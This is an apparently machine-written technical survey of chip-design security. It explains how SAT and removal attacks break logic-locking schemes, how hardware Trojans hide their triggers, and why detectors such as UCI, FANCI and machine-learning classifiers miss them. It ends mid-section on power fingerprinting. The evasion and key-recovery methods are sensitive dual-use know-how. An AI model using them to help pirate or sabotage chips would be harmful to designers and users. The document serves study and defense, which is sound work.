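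Suppose the original circuit computes y = (a AND b) OR c, and the designer adds two key gates:

```
w = (a AND b) XOR k1
y = (w OR c) XNOR k2
```

The right key is k1 = 0 and k2 = 1. An attacker could try all four keys here, but a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, a number with 39 digits.

### The SAT attack

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed that an attacker rarely needs to try keys one by one. If C(x, K) is the output of the locked circuit for input x and key K, their attack works like this:

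1. A SAT solver looks for an input x and two keys, K and K', such that C(x, K) and C(x, K') differ. Both keys must agree with everything the working chip has output so far.
2. If the solver finds them, the attacker applies x to the working chip and records the output, y.
3. The attacker adds the conditions C(x, K) = y and C(x, K') = y to the formula and returns to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, it finds any key that agrees with all the recorded outputs. This key unlocks the circuit.

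On the example, the solver might first choose a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, and then a = 0, b = 0, c = 0. The table shows the output for each key, written as k1 k2:

| Input (a b c) | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 | Working chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first query eliminates 00 and 10, and the second eliminates 11. Only 01 is left, after two of the eight possible inputs.

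The right key always reproduces the chip's output, so no query can eliminate it. K and K' give different outputs for x, so at least one of them is wrong, and each query eliminates at least one key. When all the remaining keys give the same output for every input, they all behave like the right key, which is among them, so any of them will work. The attacker's key may still differ from the designer's. For example, if two XOR key gates follow one another on the same wire, 00 and 11 both leave the signal unchanged.

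The attack is fast because one query can rule out a huge number of keys. If each query halved the number of remaining keys, as in the example, 128 queries would be enough for a 128-bit key. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) reports that attacks of this kind needed relatively few observations for keys of up to 128 bits.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik tested their attack on six published locking methods and unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95%). A variant of the attack can recover some of the key bits when the full attack fails. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) concludes that key length does not adequately measure a lock's security, and recommends reporting how many queries and how much time an attack needs.

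These results assume that the attacker can use a real chip's scan chain, the test wiring through which a factory loads and reads flip-flops. The attacker needs this access because the attack treats each flip-flop as an ordinary output of the gates before it and an ordinary input to the gates after it.

### SARLock, Anti-SAT and the price of resisting queries

A designer can try to defeat the attack by making each SAT problem hard to solve or by forcing the attacker to make too many queries. Most designers chose the second approach. Shen and Zhou noted in *Double DIP* (2017) that nobody had a solid proposal for the first.

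Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *SARLock*, proposed a circuit that compares the input with the key and flips the output if they match. An extra piece of logic prevents the flip when the key is right. With two input bits and the right key 01, the outputs are:

| Input | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 01 | right | right | right | right |
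| 10 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 11 | right | right | right | wrong |

Each query can now eliminate only one key, so an n-bit key takes 2^n − 1 queries. For 64 bits, that is about 18 billion billion queries, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion queries a second.

Anti-SAT, which Xie and Srivastava (2016), in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, proposed, uses a key with two halves, A and B. In its simplest form, it flips the output when

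```
g(X XOR A) = 1  and  g(X XOR B) = 0
```

where X is the n-bit input and g is 1 only if all its bits are 1. If A = B, the two conditions contradict each other and the output never flips, so any key with equal halves is right. If A and B differ, the output flips for exactly one input, the one that differs from A in every bit. That input exposes all the wrong keys with the same A, but these are only one in 2^n of the wrong keys, so the attacker still needs 2^n queries.

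Both schemes are weak because a wrong key still gives the right output for most inputs, as the SARLock table shows. A pirate could load a random key into a chip with a 64-bit lock and sell it, and the chip would fail on one input in 18 billion billion.

This is a general problem for locks that rely on the number of queries. Suppose every wrong key gives a wrong output for at least a share e of the inputs, and the attacker simply queries the chip with random inputs. Each query then eliminates any particular wrong key with a probability of at least e. After t queries, the expected number of wrong keys left is at most

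```
2^n (1 - e)^t  <  2^n · exp(-e·t)
```

This falls below 1 when t reaches n × 0.69 / e. For a 64-bit key:

| Share of inputs that each wrong key corrupts | Queries needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | At most about 440 |
| 1% | At most about 4,400 |
| One in a million | At most about 44 million |
| One in 2^64 (SARLock) | About 18 billion billion |

If a lock corrupts a noticeable share of the outputs, a modest number of queries therefore provides enough information to determine its key. Zhou, Rezaei and Shen (2019) call this a dilemma between query complexity and error number in *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption*. The calculation counts only queries, and a solver must still find a key that fits the answers. Designers would have to make that step hard, and they had no dependable way to do so.

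### Almost correct keys and removed locks

The SARLock paper combines its lock with an ordinary one like EPIC's to make a random key useless. The ordinary lock corrupts many outputs, while SARLock keeps the number of queries high.

Shen and Zhou broke this combination by accepting only queries that eliminate at least two wrong keys. SARLock alone never allows such a query, because each input rules out only one wrong key. The attack therefore uses its queries to solve the ordinary lock, then stops. The key it returns may still be wrong for SARLock, but then the chip fails on only one or a few inputs. If the ordinary lock has several right keys, the attack can become as slow as the original one unless the attacker can separate the two locks. Another attack, AppSAT, similarly returns a key that is probably almost correct. *K-Gate Lock* (2025) describes AppSAT as a response to Anti-SAT.

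Other attacks remove the lock without recovering the key. *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2016) describes one that uses the fact that Anti-SAT's g is almost always 0. Ordinary wires are 1 fairly often, so a gate that combines a signal that is nearly always 0 with one that is nearly always 1 stands out. The Anti-SAT block lies behind that gate. Attackers can then replace the block's output with a constant 0, which leaves the original circuit intact. The attack succeeded on every variant tried and took less than two minutes on circuits of up to 22,000 gates.

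Adding an ordinary lock doesn't prevent this. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant* (2019) describes two attacks in which the attacker first works out which key inputs belong to which lock, and can then solve one lock and remove the other.

Some defences failed for simpler reasons. One group added feedback loops to the circuit and argued that SAT solvers couldn't handle them, but according to Zhou, Jiang and Kong, the group never tried the attack on an example. Loops can stop the attack from finishing, because a wire in a loop may be able to hold either value for the same input, and the solver can then keep finding the same disagreement forever. Zhou, Jiang and Kong fixed this by adding a condition to the formula to exclude keys that leave a loop in place. Engels and colleagues recount that another scheme, CAS-Lock, could be unlocked with a key of all 0s or all 1s.

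### Stripped-functionality locking

A removal attack works if the original circuit is still intact under the lock. Yasin and others therefore proposed TTLock and stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), which alter the original circuit so that it produces wrong outputs if the lock is removed.

Sirone and Subramanyan (2018), in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*, explain TTLock with a circuit that outputs 1 if d is 1 or if at least two of a, b and c are 1. The designer picks a secret input, here abcd = 1001, and adds a gate F that flips the output for that input only:

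```
F = a AND (NOT b) AND (NOT c) AND d
```

A second part, the restoration unit, flips the output whenever the input equals the key. With the key 1001, the two flips cancel and the circuit is correct. With the key 1101, the circuit is wrong for the inputs 1001 and 1101. If an attacker removes the restoration unit, the circuit is still wrong for the input 1001.

A query with the secret input would eliminate every wrong key at once, but the attacker has at most a tiny chance of choosing it. The variant SFLL-HD flips the output for every input that differs from the secret in exactly h bits. In the four-bit example, h = 1 gives four such inputs. A larger h can corrupt many more outputs, but by the same trade-off, the attacker then needs fewer queries.

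SFLL resisted all the attacks known when Sirone and Subramanyan first wrote about it. They noticed that the designer has to build the secret into the altered circuit. In the example, anyone who finds F can read the key from its inverters. Synthesis may move the inverters, but it can't change how F behaves. Changing a from 0 to 1 can switch F on but never off, so the first key bit is 1. The same change to b can only switch F off, so the second is 0. A SAT solver can check in which direction each input can switch F.

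The attacker first has to find F among thousands of gates. Matching every gate against every possible secret would be too slow, so Sirone and Subramanyan looked for gates with the right connections and then used a SAT solver to test for properties that F must have. This method is much like the search for counters and decoders in an ordinary netlist.

The attack defeated 65 of 80 circuits locked with SFLL-HD. For 58 of the 65, it produced exactly one candidate key from the netlist alone, without a working chip. When it produced several, a second program used a working chip to determine which, if any, was right. That program can also check guesses from other sources, such as a machine-learning model. The attack doesn't cover every variant of SFLL. It also assumes the attacker knows which locking method the designer used, though an attacker who doesn't know the parameter h can try different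 values.

### A factory with a working chip

Engels and colleagues think the contest over SAT attacks has distracted researchers from easier attacks. Locking is supposed to protect against a dishonest factory, yet in most papers the attacker can only study the netlist and query the chip. A factory can also open chips, measure their internal signals and change the masks, which are the stencils it uses to make chips.

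A chip normally reads a cryptographic key only when needed and then clears it. A locked chip malfunctions as soon as its key is missing, so the key has to stay in flip-flops the whole time the chip is on. An attacker can measure those flip-flops at any point during that time, because their values don't change. The flip-flops are also easy to find in the netlist, since they take their data only from the key memory and load it only at start-up. Engels and colleagues suggest using HAL to trace them.

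Some designs, such as EPIC, give each chip its own key. In EPIC, a unit on the chip decrypts that key and checks the designer's digital signature before unlocking the circuit. A SAT attack that recovers the internal key therefore lets someone copy the unlocked design, but doesn't by itself unlock extra chips made from the original masks. Papers on SAT attacks had largely ignored this limitation. Engels and colleagues argue that a factory could measure the internal key and then make one small change to the masks so that the signature check always succeeds. Factories already have equipment for repairing masks, and a repair costs far less than making new masks.

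Engels and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, and they didn't carry out these attacks on a locked chip. But measuring signals and repairing masks are established techniques, and a locked chip must have its key available to work. The argument is strong when the attacker is a factory that can get a working chip. Engels and colleagues accept that locking stops many weaker attackers. Locking can also protect a military chip that nobody can buy, provided the original factory is honest.

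Defenders have mostly responded to attacks with new locking schemes. They have also suggested shields and sensors that detect someone opening the chip, but Engels and colleagues think these make an attack harder without removing the underlying problem. Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) worked on formal definitions of security in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, which would at least make a scheme's security claims precise.

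### Locking in 2025 and 2026

Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, concede much of the criticism, although their team includes Ozgur Sinanoglu, one of the designers of SARLock. They write that attacks have challenged most locking schemes and that attacks requiring no working chip now dominate.

One such attack, SCOPE, sets a key bit to 0 and then to 1 and runs synthesis each time. A wrong value often leaves redundant logic that the synthesis tool can delete, so the attacker can compare the sizes of the two resulting circuits to guess the correct value. Other attacks train a model to recognise the patterns that synthesis leaves around key gates. Designers responded by using multiplexers that choose between a true wire and a false one, since a multiplexer looks the same whichever input is true. MuxLink, a program that predicts which wires belong together, then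 recovered up to 100% of the key bits in one such scheme.

Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the design itself. They rewrite the circuit with only NAND and NOR gates, represent each gate by one bit, and encrypt the bits with the AES cipher. They then turn the encrypted bits back into gates, which gives a scrambled circuit with an output E where the original had O. A second circuit computes O XOR E, and a final XOR gate combines the two:

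```
E XOR (O XOR E) = O
```

The key bits control whether each of the two signals is inverted before the final gate. In tests by Karn and colleagues, this scheme did better than earlier ones against several attacks that use only the netlist. However, its equation implies that a wrong key either leaves an output correct for every input or inverts it for every input, so an attacker with a working chip could find out which outputs to invert with a single query. Karn and colleagues designed the scheme for attackers without a working chip, but attackers can buy one once the chip is on public sale.

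Logic locking can also create weaknesses. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* found that in locked encryption circuits, an attacker who deliberately loads a wrong locking key can expose more than 70% of the encryption key. An attacker who also controls other inputs can recover the entire encryption key.

### What cryptographers can prove

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of publishing a program that anyone can run but nobody can understand by reading its code. The strongest version requires that the code reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general.

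Barak and colleagues' proof uses two small programs. The first outputs a secret β when given another secret, α, and otherwise outputs 0. The second takes a program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed the first to the second and get 1. With only queries, they would have almost no chance of guessing α, and so couldn't distinguish the first program from one that always outputs 0. The code therefore reveals something that queries don't. The proof then combines the two into a single program that nobody can obfuscate in this sense.

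Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker but achievable goal. It means that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve this for all circuits, under four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. In principle, their method covers neural networks that use fixed-precision numbers. Known constructions are far too slow for use in chips.

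The security proof for indistinguishability obfuscation covers every efficient attack, as long as its assumptions hold. Claims of "provable security" for logic locking have usually covered only a particular kind of attack, for example by proving how many queries a SAT attack needs. A proof about queries doesn't cover attacks that remove the lock or find the secret in the gates. But indistinguishability obfuscation wouldn't stop a dishonest factory either, because an obfuscated circuit works for anyone who has it, so the factory could make and sell as many copies as it liked.

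### A working circuit that nobody understands

The SAT attack recovers a key without anyone understanding the design. In the two-bit example, the attacker doesn't have to know what a, b and c stand for or why the circuit combines them. The solver works just as well on a voting machine as on a video decoder, and nobody has to identify the circuit's words, modules or state machines first. It only needs a working chip to check its answer against.

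After recovering the key, the attacker can set the key inputs to those values and simplify the circuit, which produces an ordinary flat netlist. That netlist is enough to manufacture copies, but understanding how the design works still requires all of the usual analysis.

An analyst can also learn about a locked design without finding the key. Karn and colleagues point out that the gate-labelling network GNN-RE still identified modules in locked circuits. A few hundred key gates can make a large multiplier give wrong answers while leaving most of its structure in place.

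## Searching a netlist for a hardware Trojan

A hardware Trojan is malicious logic that someone has added to a chip's design without the owner's knowledge, unlike the extra gates in a locked chip, which the owner knows about. Its trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular 64-bit value arriving from memory. Its payload then causes the harm, for example by giving an ordinary program full control of the processor. Until the trigger fires, the chip works normally, much as a neural network with a backdoor does until it receives the input that activates the backdoor.

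The search is fairly easy with a golden reference, a trusted design or chip to compare with the suspect one. If the designers trust their RTL, equivalence checking can expose any change someone made to the design's behaviour during synthesis.

Comparing a netlist with its RTL won't reveal a Trojan that was already in the RTL, because both contain it. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum et al., 2010) describes two ways this could happen. A disgruntled employee could change a source file before final testing, or a supplier could hide a Trojan in a module that it sells to chip designers. The methods below are for analysts who have a netlist but no golden reference. They can't find a Trojan that a factory adds to the chip itself, because that Trojan never appears in the netlist.

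### Trojans, bugs and designers' own backdoors

An analyst can't tell from the gates alone whether they are a Trojan, a bug or a backdoor that the designer included on purpose. For example, a processor might allow access to its protected memory after a certain sequence of instructions. This is a bug if an engineer made a mistake in the access logic, a backdoor if the manufacturer added the sequence so that its staff could test chips, and a Trojan if someone added it without the knowledge of the people responsible for the design.

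Hicks and colleagues point out that accidental bugs are so common in complex systems that it is hard to prove malice. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) adds that without a complete specification, it is unclear what malicious behaviour means. With one, the paper suggests, any behaviour outside the specification could count as malicious, but that would include bugs. In practice, a detector picks out suspicious circuits and a person has to judge them.

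Very few Trojans have turned up outside laboratories, and the best-known cases are disputed:

- In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in an FPGA with military uses, the ProASIC3. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having designed any feature that would bypass the user's security, and described an internal test facility that it disabled in the chips it shipped. Even if the researchers were right about what the circuit could do, it may have been the designer's own.
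- After Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, some people speculated that a hidden "kill switch" in a chip had disabled Syrian radar. Nobody has confirmed this.
- In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The report was also about an extra chip on a board, not a change to a chip's netlist.

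There is no generally accepted public case of an outsider inserting a Trojan into the netlist of a commercial chip. This is only weak evidence that Trojans are rare, because a good one would stay hidden and a government that found one might keep quiet. The research literature is nevertheless large. *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans*, a 2025 *IEEE Access* article from Sandia National Laboratories, has 201 references even though it leaves out methods that need a finished chip. Researchers built nearly all the Trojans studied in this literature.

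### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

A trigger that fires on only one 64-bit value is hidden among 2^64 possibilities. Trying all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years, the same as for a 64-bit key in SARLock.

Random tests would repeat some values and miss others, so the chance of having hit the trigger would be only about 63% after 585 years, and about 1 in 210,000 after one day.

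An attacker can make the trigger much rarer by requiring several values in a row. Hicks and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache, has at least 2^655,872 possible states. No test suite can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker who has seen the tests can choose a condition they don't include.

Formal verification covers every input, but only for a property that someone has written down. Sturton and colleagues say that verifying the logic controlling a processor's privileged mode would have exposed the backdoor they built. But the analyst would have needed to think of checking that logic, and the same proof would not have ruled out a Trojan that leaked an encryption key.

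### Unused-circuit identification and its defeat

An attacker wants the Trojan to have no effect during testing, so a detector can look for circuits that had none. A simple detector would flag any line of RTL that the tests never ran. Hicks and colleagues show that an attacker can easily evade this check by arranging the code so that each line runs in some test but the harmful combination never occurs.

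Their alternative, unused-circuit identification (UCI), lists every pair of signals s and t in which data can flow from s to t. It then runs the designers' tests and discards a pair as soon as s and t differ. If s and t are equal in every test, UCI flags the logic between them, because a plain wire could have replaced it without changing any test result.

For example, a circuit might copy the processor's privilege bit from one register to the next unless a trigger forces the copy to 1. If the trigger never fires during testing, the copy always equals the original, so UCI flags the logic between them.

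Hicks and colleagues added three Trojans, one at a time, to the open-source Leon3 processor and applied UCI to its core. They used the tests supplied with the processor, then official certification tests, then some of their own.

| Trojan | Pairs before testing | After the supplied tests | After all tests | Of these, part of the Trojan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a program full privileges | 3,046 | 103 | 39 | 1 |
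| Redirects memory accesses | 3,098 | 110 | 46 | 8 |
| Starts hidden code in the processor | 3,051 | 103 | 39 | 1 |

UCI found all three Trojans, and the 39 or 46 pairs it flagged in each case were few enough for a person to review. In two of the three cases, 38 of the 39 flagged pairs were harmless.

A year later, Sturton and colleagues, including two of UCI's designers, defeated it. Their program listed small circuits and kept those with hidden behaviour that UCI would miss, finding 2,317 of them. In each circuit, every pair of connected signals differs at least once during normal operation, so UCI discards every pair. The circuit may behave exactly like an AND gate until the trigger fires, but no signal inside it always equals the output, so a wire could not replace any part of it.

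Sturton and colleagues put a circuit of this kind into the Leon3 processor, adding a net 12 lines of code. The processor passed its certification tests and ran Linux, and an ordinary program could take full control by running the secret instruction sequence. UCI did not flag the circuit, but only after the team added one instruction to the tests. The trigger was the same instruction twice in a row, and the original tests didn't include that instruction, so UCI detected that part of the trigger never changed. Sturton and colleagues argue that an attacker could have picked an instruction that the tests used once. This seems right, since they assume that the attacker can find out what the tests contain.

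More thorough testing makes UCI weaker against such a circuit, because each new test may make two signals differ, and UCI then discards the pair. A new test could also fire the trigger, but the chance is negligible for a 64-bit trigger. Sturton and colleagues also tried extending UCI to look for logic that a single gate could replace, and found a circuit that escaped the extended version too.

### FANCI, VeriTrust and DeTrust

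FANCI, a detector from 2013, measures how much each input of a circuit affects the output, without using tests. This measure, called the input's control value, is the fraction of all settings of the other inputs for which flipping that input changes the output.

| Circuit | Control value of each input |
| --- | --- |
| XOR of two bits | 1 |
| AND of two bits | 1/2 |
| AND of four bits | 1/8 |
| Comparison of 64 bits with a secret value | 1/2^63 |

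In the last row, flipping a bit matters only if the other 63 bits already match. FANCI can't test every combination of inputs in a large circuit, so it estimates control values from a random sample. It then flags wires with many inputs that hardly affect them. This works well for finding rare triggers, but harmless circuits can have the same property. For example, an ordinary comparison of two 64-bit addresses also gives each bit a control value of 1/2^63.

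VeriTrust, also from 2013, does use the designers' tests. For each signal, it records which input combinations occurred during the tests and lets the output take any value for the rest. If a circuit could then produce the signal without one of its inputs, VeriTrust flags that input, because it may belong to a trigger that never fired. VeriTrust can catch the circuits that Sturton and colleagues found to defeat UCI, because they had searched only for circuits whose trigger inputs have no effect until the trigger fires.

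Both detectors examine the gates between one set of flip-flops and the next, so they analyze only one clock tick at a time. DeTrust, a method for designing Trojans presented in 2014, exploits this by spreading the trigger over several ticks. Each small circuit checks a few bits and stores a partial result in a flip-flop, so its control values look like those of normal logic and FANCI does not flag it. Together, the circuits still activate the Trojan only after an extremely rare event. To evade VeriTrust, DeTrust also mixes trigger signals with ordinary ones, so that every input to each small circuit affects its output during normal operation.

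An analyst could make the rare condition visible again by examining several clock cycles together. But each additional cycle adds more inputs and more harmless logic to the analysis, and an attacker can respond by spreading the trigger over more cycles.

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust each rely on a property that most simple triggers have but that a trigger can work without. Sturton and colleagues recommended in 2011 that anyone proposing a detector state which class of malicious circuits it covers and explain why that class includes every attack that matters. Nobody has a convincing argument of this kind for netlists in general.

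### Detectors trained on known Trojans

Other researchers train detectors on netlists with labelled Trojan gates. Most of these netlists come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits to which researchers have added Trojans. A typical detector describes each gate or wire with numbers, such as how many inputs feed it and how far it is from the nearest flip-flop, and learns which values suggest a Trojan.

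A Trojan detector's recall is the share of malicious gates that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged gates that are malicious. An early detector by Hasegawa and colleagues had a recall of 82.6%, but Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, calculate from its published results that its precision was only 5.13%. They tested their own detector on 11,392 gates, 79 of which were malicious. It flagged 68 gates, of which 49 were malicious, giving a precision of 72% and a recall of 62%.

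Scores on Trust-Hub can be misleading because many of its netlists are versions of the same host circuit with different Trojans. If researchers pool all the gates and pick some at random for testing, the detector will have seen almost the same circuit during training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, using 16 netlists based on five hosts. The netlists had 49,124 gates, of which 340 were malicious. Four of the hosts had more than one version, and all but two of their 46,628 innocent gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

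They kept the detectors the same and changed only which gates they held back for testing. The table gives results for two standard methods that combine many decision trees. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Held back for testing | Random forest: recall | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: recall | XGBoost: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
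| Random gates | 85% | 0.91 | 94% | 0.95 |
| One whole netlist | 57% | 0.64 | 73% | 0.73 |
| All versions of one host | 39% | 0.46 | 55% | 0.46 |

The last row is closest to what an analyst faces with an unknown chip, but its averages obscure large differences between hosts. Recall was at least 92% with s15850 but between 11% and 20% with s38584.

Xiao and colleagues warn that five hosts are too few to support a general claim about new hardware. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar host and how much from unfamiliar Trojans. *From Trigger to Impact* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same type of payload for all seven versions of RS232, a serial port that is one of the Trust-Hub hosts. A detector trained on six of these could recognise both the seventh Trojan and the circuit around it. Either way, scores from randomly chosen gates overstate how well these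 detectors work on a new design.

In a narrower test, a contest at the 2025 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design, the chip-design software maker Cadence gave contestants the RTL of ten Trojans and some labelled netlists, then tested their programs on 60 other netlists. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the five best teams recognised only 70% of the Trojan-free netlists as clean.

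Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better with hand-written rules. One rule looks for a long chain of flip-flops with feedback whose last stages mix with other data, because one of the ten Trojans leaks a key this way. Their program, LoRD, recognised 19 of the 20 clean netlists as clean and averaged an F1 of 0.957 at picking out the malicious gates. A version of the language model BERT that they trained on the contest's netlists averaged 0.254.

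LoRD is good evidence that known Trojans remain recognisable after synthesis, but it works like the library searches used to identify adders and multipliers, so it finds only Trojans for which someone has written a rule. Several of its rules also use wire names that show which wires belong to the same word, and an analyst who starts from a chip wouldn't have those names.

### Designs with millions of gates

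Trust-Hub circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, far fewer than most commercial chips. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) builds larger tests by adding harmless, Trojan-like circuits to seven netlists. These netlists have 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes, most of which are wires.

To choose hiding places, they used a standard measure of how hard it is to set each wire to 0 or 1 and to observe the result. For an AND gate, the difficulty of getting a 1 is the sum of the difficulties of setting each input to 1, plus one. The difficulty of getting a 0 is the difficulty of setting the easiest input to 0, plus one. If 64 chip inputs, each with a difficulty of 1, feed an AND gate, the difficulty of getting a 1 at its output is 65, and the difficulty of getting a 0 is 2.

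They then tried three detectors trained on Trust-Hub. HW2VEC, a graph neural network, couldn't process the four largest netlists, and on all but the smallest of the rest it did no better than chance on the rarest signals. Netwise and NetVGE could process all the large netlists and highlighted some wires near the triggers, but couldn't pinpoint the triggers. NetVGE's accuracy was between 49% and 70%. The abstract describes these results as a failure to detect the Trojans, which slightly overstates how badly the detectors did, but no analyst could rely on any of the three.

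In July 2026, the same team presented a method that doesn't need labelled Trojans (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026, *ADVERSARIAL*). It first converts the netlist into two-input AND gates and inverters and merges identical parts. A program then learns which kinds of connection are common in the design and ranks every node by how unusual its connections are. An analyst checks the most unusual nodes first. The method relies on large designs repeating the same structures many times, which should make a Trojan stand out.

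The largest test design, a small processor with AES encryption circuits, had 9.87 million nodes, of which 171 belonged to Trojans. The top 10% of the list contained 154 of the 171 (90%), but the top 5% contained only 42%. Searching the top 10% is far better than searching at random, but the analyst would still have to inspect 987,000 nodes, or about 6,400 for each malicious one.

Results on the smaller Trust-Hub circuits varied widely. The top 10% of the list contained every malicious node in one circuit but only 10% of them in another, no better than picking nodes at random. In each of the six larger designs, the top 10% contained 90% of the malicious nodes. This is surprisingly uniform for designs that range from 14,000 to 9.87 million nodes, so a test by another team would be valuable.

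The Trust-Hub circuits in these tests also contained no built-in test logic, which can look like a trigger because it is seldom active. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that methods based on rarity often flag harmless counters too. The top bit of a 64-bit counter that advances a billion times a second first changes after 292 years, so it changes about as rarely as a 64-bit trigger fires.

Popryho and colleagues accept that a Trojan with the same structure as its surroundings could escape detection, but they think building one would be impractical. They didn't test this claim against an attacker who knew the method, and DeTrust gives reason to doubt it.

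### One hundred malicious gates in ten million

Suppose a chip has 10 million gates, of which 100 belong to a Trojan. A detector flags 90% of the malicious gates and 1% of the innocent ones:

```
malicious gates flagged:  0.90 × 100        =      90
innocent gates flagged:   0.01 × 9,999,900  ≈ 100,000
```

Fewer than one flagged gate in 1,000 is malicious. An analyst who spent a minute on each flagged gate would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. To keep innocent gates to half the list, the detector could flag no more than nine innocent gates in every million.

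Accuracy is useless here, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 99.999% of the gates correctly. Precision measured on a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on how common malicious gates are. About one gate in 144 was malicious in the test set that Whitten and colleagues used, compared with one in 100,000 on the imaginary chip. The table applies published error rates to that chip. The last detector, BERT-HIT, is another language model trained on netlists. Zhang, Tehrani and colleagues tested it on Trust-Hub in *BERT-HIT*.

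| Detector | Malicious gates flagged | Innocent gates flagged | Share of flagged gates that are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | 83 | 5,050,000 | 0.002% |
| Whitten and colleagues | 62 | 17,000 | 0.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, random forest on an unfamiliar host | 39 | 31,000 | 0.1% |
| BERT-HIT | 95 | 340,000 | 0.03% |

The detector with 72% precision on its own test set would have 0.4% precision on this chip, even if its error rates stayed the same on a much larger and less familiar design.

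False alarms would also outnumber real Trojans when checking whole chips. If one design in 1,000 contained a Trojan, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of clean designs, as LoRD did in the contest, would raise about 50 false alarms for each real Trojan. At the 30% error rate of the top five teams, it would raise about 300.

### Flagging regions instead of gates

A Trojan's gates connect to one another, so a detector can look for suspicious regions. Suppose an analyst divides the 10 million gates into 100,000 regions of 100 gates, and the Trojan fills one of them. The detector flags about 90 gates in that region and an average of one in each of the others, or about 100,000 false alarms in total. If the false alarms are independent, the analyst can rule out practically all of them by looking only at regions with at least 10 flagged gates, because the chance that even one Trojan-free region has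 that many is less than 1%.

False alarms are not independent, however. A detector that mistakes one gate of a counter for part of a trigger will probably make the same mistake about its neighbours. In the extreme case, the false alarms fill 1% of the regions completely and leave the rest untouched:

| | Innocent items to inspect | Malicious items found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single gates | 100,000 gates | 90 gates |
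| Regions, independent false alarms | Almost certainly none | 1 region |
| Regions, false alarms that fill whole regions | 1,000 regions | 1 region |

In the last row, the analyst has a much shorter list, and recognising a whole counter is quicker than judging its 100 gates one at a time. But about one item in 1,000 is malicious, almost the same share as before. Real detectors fall somewhere between the last two rows.

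Grouping also depends on the Trojan being in one place. If the attacker spreads the Trojan's 100 gates evenly over 20 regions, each region has only five malicious gates, and a threshold of 10 will almost certainly miss them all. Lowering the threshold to five would catch about 16 of the 20 regions, but about 340 Trojan-free regions would also reach the threshold, even if false alarms were independent.

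The analyst must also find the module boundaries in a flat netlist, which is an unsolved problem. Nader Tehrani and colleagues attribute BERT's poor results partly to the fact that it classified gates one by one, when the task was to find a connected set. They add that much of what distinguishes a Trojan lies at its boundary with the host circuit, and synthesis can blur that boundary.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues combine a suspected trigger, its payload and the signals it could affect into one region, then rank regions by how much damage they could do, which gives the analyst a sensible order to work in. They report 95% accuracy in identifying what kind of harm a Trojan does, but all 20 netlists they list contain Trojans, so this figure doesn't measure how many Trojan-free regions the method would flag.

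Hicks and colleagues designed BlueChip to tolerate false alarms. It removes every circuit that UCI flags. If the processor later reaches a point where a removed circuit would have made a difference, it stops and software carries out the instruction in another way. Removing harmless circuits therefore only slows the processor, by less than 2% on average in their tests. This works for processors because the instruction set specifies what each instruction should do, so the software can be written without knowing what the missing gates were for. BlueChip offers no protection against a Trojan that the detector misses, and the circuit that defeated UCI also defeated BlueChip.

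## Measuring or photographing a chip to find a Trojan

A factory can add a Trojan without changing any file the customer has, so the customer has to look for it in the finished chip. Ordinary tests are unlikely to activate the Trojan's trigger, because the programs that generate them use a netlist that doesn't contain the Trojan's gates. That leaves two approaches. Side-channel fingerprinting measures a physical effect of the chip's operation, such as its power use, timing or radio emissions, and compares it with the same measurement from trusted chips. Structural inspection strips and photographs the chip, as in recovering a netlist from silicon, and compares the pictures with the layout the customer sent to the factory.

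### Fingerprinting by power use

Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed the standard method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*:

1. Take a few chips from the batch, run the same test inputs on each and record the power they use.
2. Calculate a fingerprint from the recordings, which describes the normal signal and how much it varies between chips.
3. Take those few chips apart and compare them with the layout to make sure they are clean.
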